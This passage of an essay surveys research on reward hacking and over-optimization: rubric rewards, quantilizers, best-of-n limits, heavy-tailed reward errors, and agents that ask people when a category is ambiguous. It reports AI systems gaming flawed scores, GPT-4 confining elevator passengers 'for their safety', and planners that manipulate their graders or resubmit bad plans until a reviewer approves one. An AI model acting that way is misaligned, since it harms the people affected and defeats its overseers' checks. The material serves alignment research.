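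Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with rubrics from different versions of the method. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

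| Training | General win rate | Health win rate | Finance win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| Rubric from the question alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
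| Revised with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Better and more varied answers led to better rubrics in all three subjects. But a rubric written without seeing any answers had a lower win rate than plain imitation on general and health questions. The results favor rules worked out from excellent examples, but they don't show that rules in general beat examples.

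The comparison with reward models is the best evidence that rubrics ignore accidental features. On health questions, a reward model trained on the starting model's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. One trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did worse, at 22.4% and 0.280. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left HealthBench at 0.303, so the extra examples may have taught mainly style that appeals to a judge. The best rubric did better on both measures. But the reward model was small, built on Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them, so some of the rubric's advantage may come from the larger models' knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have succeeded with reward models trained on up to 20 million high-quality examples, compared with about 5,000 here.

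In longer training runs, the models trained with the first rubric or a single revision peaked early, and then their win rates and benchmark scores dropped quickly. Models trained with rubrics revised repeatedly on diverse answers maintained their performance for much longer before declining late in training. Better rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar peak and decline.

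The rubrics also remained weak where accuracy matters most according to the theorem. Given two answers from the stronger Qwen model, the first rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the best revised ones 49.2%. Ties counted as errors, so these figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than chance, but even the best ones failed to pick the preferred answer in about half the pairs. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison, but this makes the separate professional benchmarks better evidence of real improvement.

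### No vehicles in the park

A criterion can be unclear when its words are unclear. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argues that a general word has a core of standard cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which share some features of the standard cases but lack others. Logic can't settle the debatable cases, so someone has to decide them. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term *open texture* for the underlying difficulty that, however carefully people define an ordinary word, a case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle.

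"Vehicle" is itself a learned category, and so is "safe" in "safe for a person to eat". A judge model that applies a rubric uses its own learned category for each important word. A planner searching for the cheapest burrito that passes will favor those at the edge of what the judge classifies as safe, so the rule has only moved the original problem from "burrito" to "safe".

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the elevator for their safety. The rule didn't specify whether "harm" meant infection or confinement, so GPT-4 had to choose an interpretation.

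He and his colleagues also measured how often judges disagree. Five language models judged whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. These were ordinary conversations that no planner had searched for. The judges may have disagreed partly because such a rule has no obvious bearing on most requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

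Defenders of rules can reasonably reply that a rule with uncertain edges can still have a clear core. As Schauer notes, nobody thinks a bed of poppies is a vehicle, even if no one has ever asked. A rule can therefore settle many cases its author never considered, including some very unusual ones. A kilogram of botulinum toxin is far outside the range of the burrito examples, but it clearly isn't "safe to eat".

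People can also rewrite a rule to reduce disagreement. He and colleagues had a language model revise five rules, then had one judge apply them under 12 different strategies of legal interpretation. On a scale from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split), average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Most of the people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But one rule changed from requiring answers to "discourage and oppose" torture to requiring that they "not promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one, so agreement may have risen partly because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author wanted.

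More specific criteria have clearer boundaries but cover fewer cases. Shan and Shao describe a system that revises its own rubrics during training. It changed "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48", which almost any judge can apply but which is useful for only one problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which considers rewarding legal AI systems with formally checked law, similarly treats deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules as the easier material.

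This weakens the evidence that rules generalize to unfamiliar cases. Each successful rubric applied to one question, so it had to generalize only to new answers to that question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of generic criteria, such as that the answer is concise and contains correct information. The list did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. "Safe for a person to eat" is closer to these generic criteria.

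### Conditions nobody wrote down

A rule can also give the wrong result when all its words are clear. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart by imagining a group that wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. People might argue over whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, so Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a station forbids sleeping to keep people from living there, and a passenger dozes off while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger is certainly asleep, but the rule's author probably didn't want to exclude tired travelers.

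Omissions can also make a rule too permissive. In the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. Both the majority and the dissenting judge accepted that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the inheritance, but the court refused to let him have it. Murder would have been a useful step for a planner told to maximize an inheritance under the literal statute.

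Rubric authors try to cover such cases with pitfall criteria, which made up 13% of the criteria in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues. When they removed the pitfalls, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They attribute this to the need to anticipate how the model will go wrong when writing a useful pitfall, which the language models that wrote these rubrics may not be good at. The result suggests that adding a few guesses about likely mistakes gives little protection, though it doesn't show that pitfalls are useless.

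A broad rule can still omit less than a list of dangers does, and people can check it for gaps before training starts. Inspecting a reward model for a missing condition is much harder. But reading a rule reveals a gap only if someone thinks of the missing case, and the legislators who wrote the inheritance statute had apparently not thought of a case like Palmer's.

Another remedy is to have the judge apply the purpose of a rule as well as its words. When a literal reading and a purpose-based reading gave opposite verdicts, the default judgments of the five judge models studied by He and colleagues already matched the purpose-based one more often, although this varied by rule. An overall rating also lets a judge mark down a serious fault that no criterion mentions, which may be one reason overall ratings worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. A purpose-based reading would probably excuse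 the sleeping passenger, but it also gives the judge's own idea of what people want more influence over the score. A planner can exploit errors in that idea as easily as errors in any other learned category.

### Different rules that fit the same examples

Many rubrics come from examples, which may not determine which rule is right, just as the original six rolls fit both "longer than 5 inches" and "between 5 and 9 inches". Hart describes a judge who defines "vehicle" by three features of an ordinary car: it normally runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. Someone else could start from the same car, define a vehicle as "a machine for carrying people", and ban bicycles too.

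The medical example has the same ambiguity. One answer called for urgent imaging, and the other explained in more detail how an infected tear sac could have led to the clot. GPT-4.1 wrote a criterion that rewarded the call for imaging, but another writer could have rewarded the explanation and reversed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues use several varied pairs, which should help because a mistaken criterion is less likely to fit all of them.

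*OpenRubrics* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones, then discards rubrics that don't reproduce the preferences. This filter can't distinguish between two rules that both fit the preferences.

A person who states a rule may know things that the examples don't show. For instance, the person who rejected the 12-inch roll knows whether it was too long or had fallen on the floor. This is the strongest reason to ask people for rules instead of inferring rules from their choices. The experiments suggest that what a rule's author knows matters more than whether the author is a person. In the medical comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics the model wrote without the reference answers.

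When nobody knows which rule is right, a system can keep several. Shan and Shao suggest optimizing across multiple plausible versions of a rubric, though they list this as an idea that still needs testing. A planner that had to satisfy both burrito rules would make nothing longer than 9 inches. Requiring items to satisfy every plausible rule therefore produces something like the narrow boundary around known examples, with the same risk of excluding good new items. The result also depends on which rules are included, since neither length rule excludes toxins and a poisoned 7-inch burrito would satisfy both.

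## The case for limiting the search or stopping to ask

People who favor limiting the search argue that every learned category has errors and that a strong enough search will find them. If one candidate in a million is a harmful item with the top score, a search through 100 candidates has a 0.01% chance of finding one, a search through a million has a 63% chance, and a search through ten million will almost certainly find one. Proponents therefore expect mistakes like accepting the poisoned burrito to continue however an agent represents the category, and they propose changing how the agent uses the score.

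### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option under ordinary behavior, such as a human cook's. The agent ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by its ordinary probability. With q = 1, it behaves like the cook. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only things the cook might do.

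This rule limits harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of option a. The options that the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. Every other option gets zero. The agent's probability of choosing a, written Q(a), is therefore at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that option a does, and c is never negative, then

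Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

If an agent picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of ordinary actions, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary action. Suppose one burrito in a million from an ordinary cook is deadly. With q = 0.01, the agent in effect takes a million ordinary burritos, keeps the 10,000 with the highest scores and picks one at random. At worst the deadly one is among them, so the risk is at most one in ten thousand. A maximizer would choose the deadly burrito every time if it had the top score.

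According to MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. To keep the limit for every possible kind of harm, an agent can't choose any option a with probability greater than D(a)/q, and it does best by giving the top options that full probability. Choosing randomly also avoids a problem with agents that accept anything above a threshold. Such an agent might build a maximizer, since that reliably meets the threshold. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do.

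The limit covers a single decision. An agent that makes 10,000 burritos, each with a one in ten thousand chance of being deadly, should expect to make one deadly burrito. Harm that depends on a combination of decisions can grow faster. Suppose a preservative is dangerous only if the cook uses it two days in a row. An ordinary cook uses it one day in a thousand, so the chance of using it on any given pair of consecutive days is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might use it one day in ten, which raises that chance to one in a hundred. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent across decisions, which rules out cases like the preservative.

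### How selective to be

A smaller q gives higher scores and a weaker limit on harm. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats true value as the score plus whatever the score omits. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least −k for ordinary behavior, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus k/q.

As an example, let ordinary scores be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and let k be 0.005.

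| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the cook) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The guarantee is best at q = √(2k), which is 0.1 here. At q = 0.01, which is ten times more selective, the guarantee is no better than it is for copying the cook. If k were 0.5 or more, copying the cook would have the best guarantee.

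The result assumes that the omitted part is never positive. Suppose half of a cook's ordinary recipes have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden loss of 100. The hidden effects average zero, so the cook looks safe, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. When losses are limited but benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether the assumption of no hidden benefits fits any very important task.

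Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with flawed scores. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, but it was scored on how far right it was. The optimizer parked on the right-hand hill and never finished. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but it was scored on how far it leaned, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. The third was video pinball with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

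Quantilizers outperformed the optimizer in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. Small training samples may partly explain the weaker results, since the top tenth of the 380 recorded pinball games is only 38. The experiments support limiting the search when the score is badly wrong, but they give less reason to use the score at all rather than plain imitation.

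### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to limit a search, and developers already use it. Each of the n draws has probability D(a) of producing option a, so the chance that a is among the candidates is at most n · D(a). Taking the best of 100 draws therefore has the same hundredfold limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 100 scores 0.990 on average, and the quantilizer scores 0.995.

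Researchers usually measure how far a method moves from ordinary behavior by *KL divergence*. For each option, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its ordinary one, then average over the options that the new method chooses. The result is in units called nats. For best-of-n it has a simple formula if no two options tie. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert each score to its rank u among ordinary answers, so that u is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1), and the divergence is

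∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. The divergence grows slowly because it is an average of logarithms, while the upper limit on the probability of a rare harm rises in proportion to n. Going from 100 candidates to a million multiplies the divergence by only about 3.5, but it can make a rare harm 10,000 times more likely.

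Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem meant to show that, as n grows, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If so, a developer with some gold scores could find the best n and stop there. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. For example, if quality were u − 0.5u^10 + 0.1u^100, its average would rise until n = 7, fall until n is about 140, and then rise again. The conclusion holds when quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the usual worry.

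The hundredfold limit also applies to scoring errors. Let ε² be the average squared error on ordinary answers. Selecting the best of n can multiply that average by at most n, so the typical error on the chosen answer is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1 for 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to show that the loss from best-of-n has two parts. One shrinks with n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an excellent answer, and the other grows as √n. The paper also proves that the loss is this large in some cases.

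Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that sets the strength of the limit separately from the number of candidates. If an answer's score r is above λ, the agent multiplies the answer's ordinary probability by (r − λ)/β. Otherwise, it sets the probability to zero. β sets the strength of the limit, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight rises only linearly with the score, so one vastly overrated answer can't dominate the choice. They prove that for a fixed β, performance never drops below a certain floor, however many candidates the agent draws.

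### Does more search hurt in practice?

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. The robot's control model generated N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, such as noise in object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

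More search helped a little on average, even though the faulty simulator's score was wrong. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The harm was concentrated in particular tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completions fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When it had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they showed the effect, and each figure comes from ten attempts.

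Discarding every candidate that the simulator predicts will be unsafe can fail more often as the number of candidates grows. Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to saved sets of candidates and counted the decisions where the chosen action was unsafe anyway. The count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. The larger sets contained more high-scoring actions that the simulator wrongly predicted would be safe.

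Softening the choice helped more. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the robot picked one at random, favoring higher scores. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was similar when the arm responded too strongly, but small when the error was noise in object positions. No single degree of softness worked best for every error. Soft selection with a faulty simulator completed slightly more tasks safely than strict selection with an accurate one, perhaps because even the accurate simulator predicted only five control steps ahead.

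### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another way to limit a search is to lower the score of anything unfamiliar. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, then keep the answer with the highest adjusted score out of n.

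The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and was also tested on harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Score minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
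| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Without the penalty, searching through 512 answers was much worse than stopping earlier. The penalty removed most of this decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. These results strongly support staying close to known examples when a score is unreliable. But some of the gain may come from format, because a predictor trained on typical answers may mostly be recognizing how they are laid out. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

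Yu and colleagues consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it penalizes all departures from ordinary behavior equally, even harmless ones. Their own penalty depends on the reward model's internal activity. When they replaced that activity with the output of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Developers who train a language model against a score usually subtract a penalty proportional to KL divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Errors that don't meet this definition are *light-tailed*.

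Suppose training changes the model so that a share 10/t of its answers have errors larger than t. Each of those answers gains at least t points, so the average score rises by at least about 10 points for any large t. The divergence depends on how rare such answers were before training. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^−t.

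| t | Share of answers changed | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can behave normally 99.999% of the time and still collect the 10 points at almost no penalty. All of those points are error, so its answers are no better than before. With the light tail, the same gain incurs a penalty of about 10 nats in every row, and real improvements can compete with it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They don't claim that training will reach the catastrophic solution whenever one exists, since the outcome also depends on how training proceeds.

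They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling on random text, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would rate highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

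This result is reassuring about one way of failing, but the two models tested are now old. The test also measured the tail of the whole score instead of the tail of its error, and a stronger search might have found worse results. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that training against reward models eventually lowers true quality, which this result doesn't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were related to quality.

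One of their examples shows how much this can matter. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and scoring errors occur only for items with quality between −1 and 1. Those errors are light-tailed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. But an item that scores 10 is far more likely to have middling quality and a large positive error than to have a quality of 10. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore leaves average quality at about 1.

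Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when goal and error are related and jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, items that score above a high threshold m have an average goal value of about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 3 and b = 1, as in the earlier noise example, a covariance c of 0.5 lowers the share of the score that is real value from 0.75 to 0.70, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it to 0.83. Choosing higher scores still improves the goal in both cases. However, Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. That assumption fails with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The same formula then gives −0.25m, so choosing higher scores makes the goal worse even without heavy tails.

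In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors fall mostly on items that are worth almost nothing, so average goal value drops toward zero as the score threshold rises. Items that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above m is 1/m², and about 0.000001 if that chance is 1/m³. The lighter tail does more damage here because its large errors tend to fall on items worth even less. This is one constructed case, but it means that a developer can't judge the danger from the size of the errors alone.

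### Capping the score

A bounded score removes the reward for searching for enormous errors. If every answer scores between 0 and 1, changing one answer in 100,000 can raise the average by at most 0.00001. The cap has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average score makes matters worse, because a model with heavy-tailed errors can reach any average through a few extreme answers and then gets no further reward for improving the others.

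Capping a score doesn't correct errors below the cap. The relative score in the burrito example never exceeds 1, but a 20-inch burrito still scored 0.98. A cap can also erase differences that matter. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent that trades stocks for a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* suggests pass-or-fail grading. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, all of them gain by teaching to the test. If it pays a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, good teachers who expect to pass anyway can teach properly, while weak ones still teach to the test. The suggestion relies on teachers caring somewhat about real learning, whereas a planner with no goal besides the score would pass by whatever method was easiest.

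### Lost performance and unsafe baselines

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the KL penalty and the quantilizer in one family. Both use the ratio of an option's new probability to its ordinary one. The KL penalty uses the average logarithm of this ratio, and the quantilizer limits its largest value. In the last row of the heavy-tail example, answers with errors above a million became ten trillion times more common, while the KL penalty stayed close to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make no answer more than a hundred times more common, so the average error could not exceed about 7 points.

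The same limit applies to good results. The post also describes an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way a person would. If its imitation of a human solver succeeds once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will succeed at most once in ten thousand. A quantilizer is therefore as unlikely to find a harmless new cure that no chemist would have tried as it is to find a new poison. The method suits tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

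The guarantee also depends on a safe baseline. If one ordinary burrito in a thousand is deadly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may make a deadly one up to 10% of the time. If one in a hundred is deadly, that bound rises to 100% and gives no protection. Developers would usually get the baseline by training an imitator, whose mistakes then become part of the baseline. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk takes millions of observations, or a good reason to believe the risk is low.

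The LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* suggests that a quantilizer might be safer if it discarded the top 0.1% of options and chose from the rest of the top 1%. This would remove all the disasters if their scores all fall in that top 0.1%. Otherwise, the limit on harm rises only from 100 to 111 times the ordinary level. One reply accepts this for simple tasks such as stacking blocks. Another warns that small mistakes about the tail of the errors can greatly change the best place to cut.

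### Agents that search for their evaluator's mistakes

All these methods weaken the search for high scores but keep it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that designers shouldn't build the search that way. In many proposals, one part of a system suggests plans and aims to get high grades for them from another part. The plan with the highest grade may be one that deceives or manipulates the grader. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader without such weaknesses, so a stronger planner makes the design more dangerous. Turner sees this as a flaw in the design, not an unavoidable difficulty of alignment.

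An agent can instead care about the result itself. A cook who wants to serve a good dinner considers a few sensible dishes and picks one. The cook may sometimes imagine what a food critic would think, but has no reason to look for a dish that would trick the critic, unlike a cook who wants only the critic's highest mark.

Turner rejects the argument that agents that maximize will outcompete those that don't. He thinks maximizers are at a disadvantage because they waste effort searching all possible plans for high grades and defending their own evaluators against whatever that search turns up. A contributor to another online discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust*, objects that systems that only predict human actions don't search for flaws in an evaluator, but will probably struggle to exceed human ability or handle new tasks. The contributor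 could not think of a design for a powerful reinforcement-learning agent that avoids such a search.

Turner's argument is strongest against a search over every possible plan and weaker against an agent that thinks of ten ordinary plans and compares them, which is close to best-of-n with a small n. The argument also moves the problem to training, where developers have to use some reward for good dinners to produce an agent that cares about good dinners. If that reward has the usual errors, the agent may come to care about something slightly different, such as dinners that photograph well.

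### Noticing ambiguity and asking

An agent can also stop when its examples no longer determine what the category means. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, uses the term *concept extrapolation* for extending a category beyond the situations in which a system learned it. The system keeps several versions of the category that fit its examples and detects when they start to give different answers. It can then ask a person which version is right, or choose something that fits every version.

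The rules "longer than 5 inches" and "between 5 and 9 inches" agree on the six original rolls and on any other roll up to 9 inches. They disagree at 20 inches, so the agent asks whether a 20-inch roll is still a burrito, and the answer eliminates one of them. The same approach would help the video-game agent whose coin was always at the end of the level, because it could ask once the coin moved. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the remaining rules, so ten questions could in principle distinguish among about a thousand.

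Unlike a quantilizer, an agent that asks can go far beyond ordinary behavior once it has permission. It can also improve the category as it goes. But it asks only about differences between the versions of the category it has thought of. If neither version mentions toxins, the poisoned burrito fits both, and the agent has no reason to ask.

A measure of strangeness, like the one Yu and colleagues use, could prompt questions about dangers that no version covers. It would also prompt many unnecessary questions, because with only a few approved examples, nearly every good new burrito is unusual on some measurement. A person who has to approve nearly every burrito saves little work compared with cooking them, and may stop reading the questions.

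A person's answers can also be wrong. Khattar and colleagues found that larger searches selected more unsafe actions that their simulator had marked as safe, and a person who relied on the same simulator would have approved them. Repeated requests also become a search for mistakes in the person's judgment. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each bad plan. An agent that submits 100 different bad plans then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of requests helps, as does asking what the category means instead of whether a finished plan looks acceptable.

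Even a sincere question about what a category means may have no settled answer. Someone who has never seen a 20-inch burrito has to decide on the spot whether the category includes it, and two people who learned the category from the same examples may decide differently.

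## Do people follow the rule or the nearest example?

Psychologists have studied how people make that kind of decision by teaching volunteers a category from examples, then asking about items unlike any of them. People who agree almost perfectly about the training examples often disagree about the new items. If everyone extended the category in the same way, the intended category would be clear even for the extreme items that a planner reaches, and a designer could build an agent that extended it that way too.

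### Rectangles with two exceptions

When the person in the burrito example rejected one 12-inch roll, it was unclear whether a 20-inch roll was still acceptable. Erickson and Kruschke gave people a similar problem. They used rectangles with a vertical line inside, and the rectangle's height and the line's position could each take ten values. Most of the training rectangles followed a rule on one of these dimensions, such as "tall ones belong to group 1 and short ones to group 2". Two exceptions had their own labels, which participants had to memorize. The most extreme values on both dimensions never appeared in training.

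In the version published in 1998, two of the test rectangles were equally far from the rule's boundary, but one was closer to an exception. People who judged by similarity to stored examples should have given the closer one the exception's label more often. Participants gave that label to the closer one 11% of the time and to the other 10% of the time.

An exemplar model can reproduce this single result by putting nearly all its attention on the dimension the rule uses. But it did much worse on the full set of test items than ATRIUM, the hybrid model that relies on a rule unless an item resembles a memorized exception.

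However, the screen also showed each rectangle's value on each dimension as a number, to make a hard task easier. Defenders of exemplar models suspected that participants had stored the numbers along with the shapes, which would change how similar the items seemed. In 2000 they repeated the experiment without the numbers. Of 156 students, 96 learned both the ordinary rectangles and the exceptions well enough to be included in the analysis.

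| | Numbers shown (1998) | No numbers (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Exception's label for the rectangle nearer an exception | 11% | 34% |
| Exception's label for the other rectangle | 10% | 4% |
| Variance in answers explained by ATRIUM | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Variance in answers explained by the exemplar model | 89.9% | 97.3% |

Without the numbers, similarity to the exception strongly affected people's answers. The exemplar model fit those answers almost as well as ATRIUM, with only three adjustable settings to ATRIUM's eight. ATRIUM still scores better on AIC, a common correction for extra settings, but the exemplar model scores better on BIC, a stricter one.

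The second experiment also gave students 30 seconds to answer instead of 6, let the best three win $25, and played no tone after a mistake. The extra time could itself have changed how they decided, so the numbers may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who learned the same rectangles extended the categories differently under different conditions. A designer who collects human judgments about burritos might likewise get different answers about a 20-inch burrito depending on whether the pictures include measurements.

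### Can stored examples imitate a rule?

In 2002, the same two researchers again reported that people gave rule-like answers, even for new items that were most similar to a known exception. In 2007, other researchers showed that an exemplar model could produce this pattern if each stored example had its own sensitivity or attention weights.

In the burrito example, suppose the rejected 12-inch roll has a sensitivity of 3 and every other stored example has a sensitivity of 1. The 12-inch roll's influence fades so quickly with distance that a 20-inch roll gets a relative score of 0.98, the same as before anyone rejected the 12-inch one. The 12-inch roll itself still scores only 0.03. The learner has stored only examples, yet it treats the 12-inch roll as an isolated exception to the rule "longer than 5 inches".

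This works only because the relative score compares very small numbers. At 20 inches, every similarity is below 0.00001. The 2007 analysis also found that the exemplar model gave rule-like answers only if its choice formula was sensitive to small differences near zero. Adding the constant k = 0.1, which stood for "neither" in the earlier calculations, would lower the score at 20 inches from 0.98 to 0.00009. So adding that constant to keep a planner from making enormous burritos also prevents the model from extending rules the way many people do.

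*Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) reports a new experiment with rules and exceptions in which people again gave rule-like answers. The revised exemplar model did not account for these answers, and a hybrid of rules and stored examples described them better. Evidence from this kind of task therefore leans toward a hybrid, although the result without numbers on the screen shows that people don't always ignore a nearby exception.

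### A combination that never appeared

Patterns and nearby examples can also conflict when there are no exceptions. Suppose a person accepts rolls that are short and thin or long and thick, and rejects rolls that are short and thick. They haven't yet seen a long, thin roll. Similarity favors accepting it, because it shares one feature with each kind of accepted roll and none with the rejected kind. But every accepted roll is either short and thin or long and thick, so anyone who noticed that thickness goes with length in the accepted rolls, and not in the rejected ones, would reject the long, thin roll.

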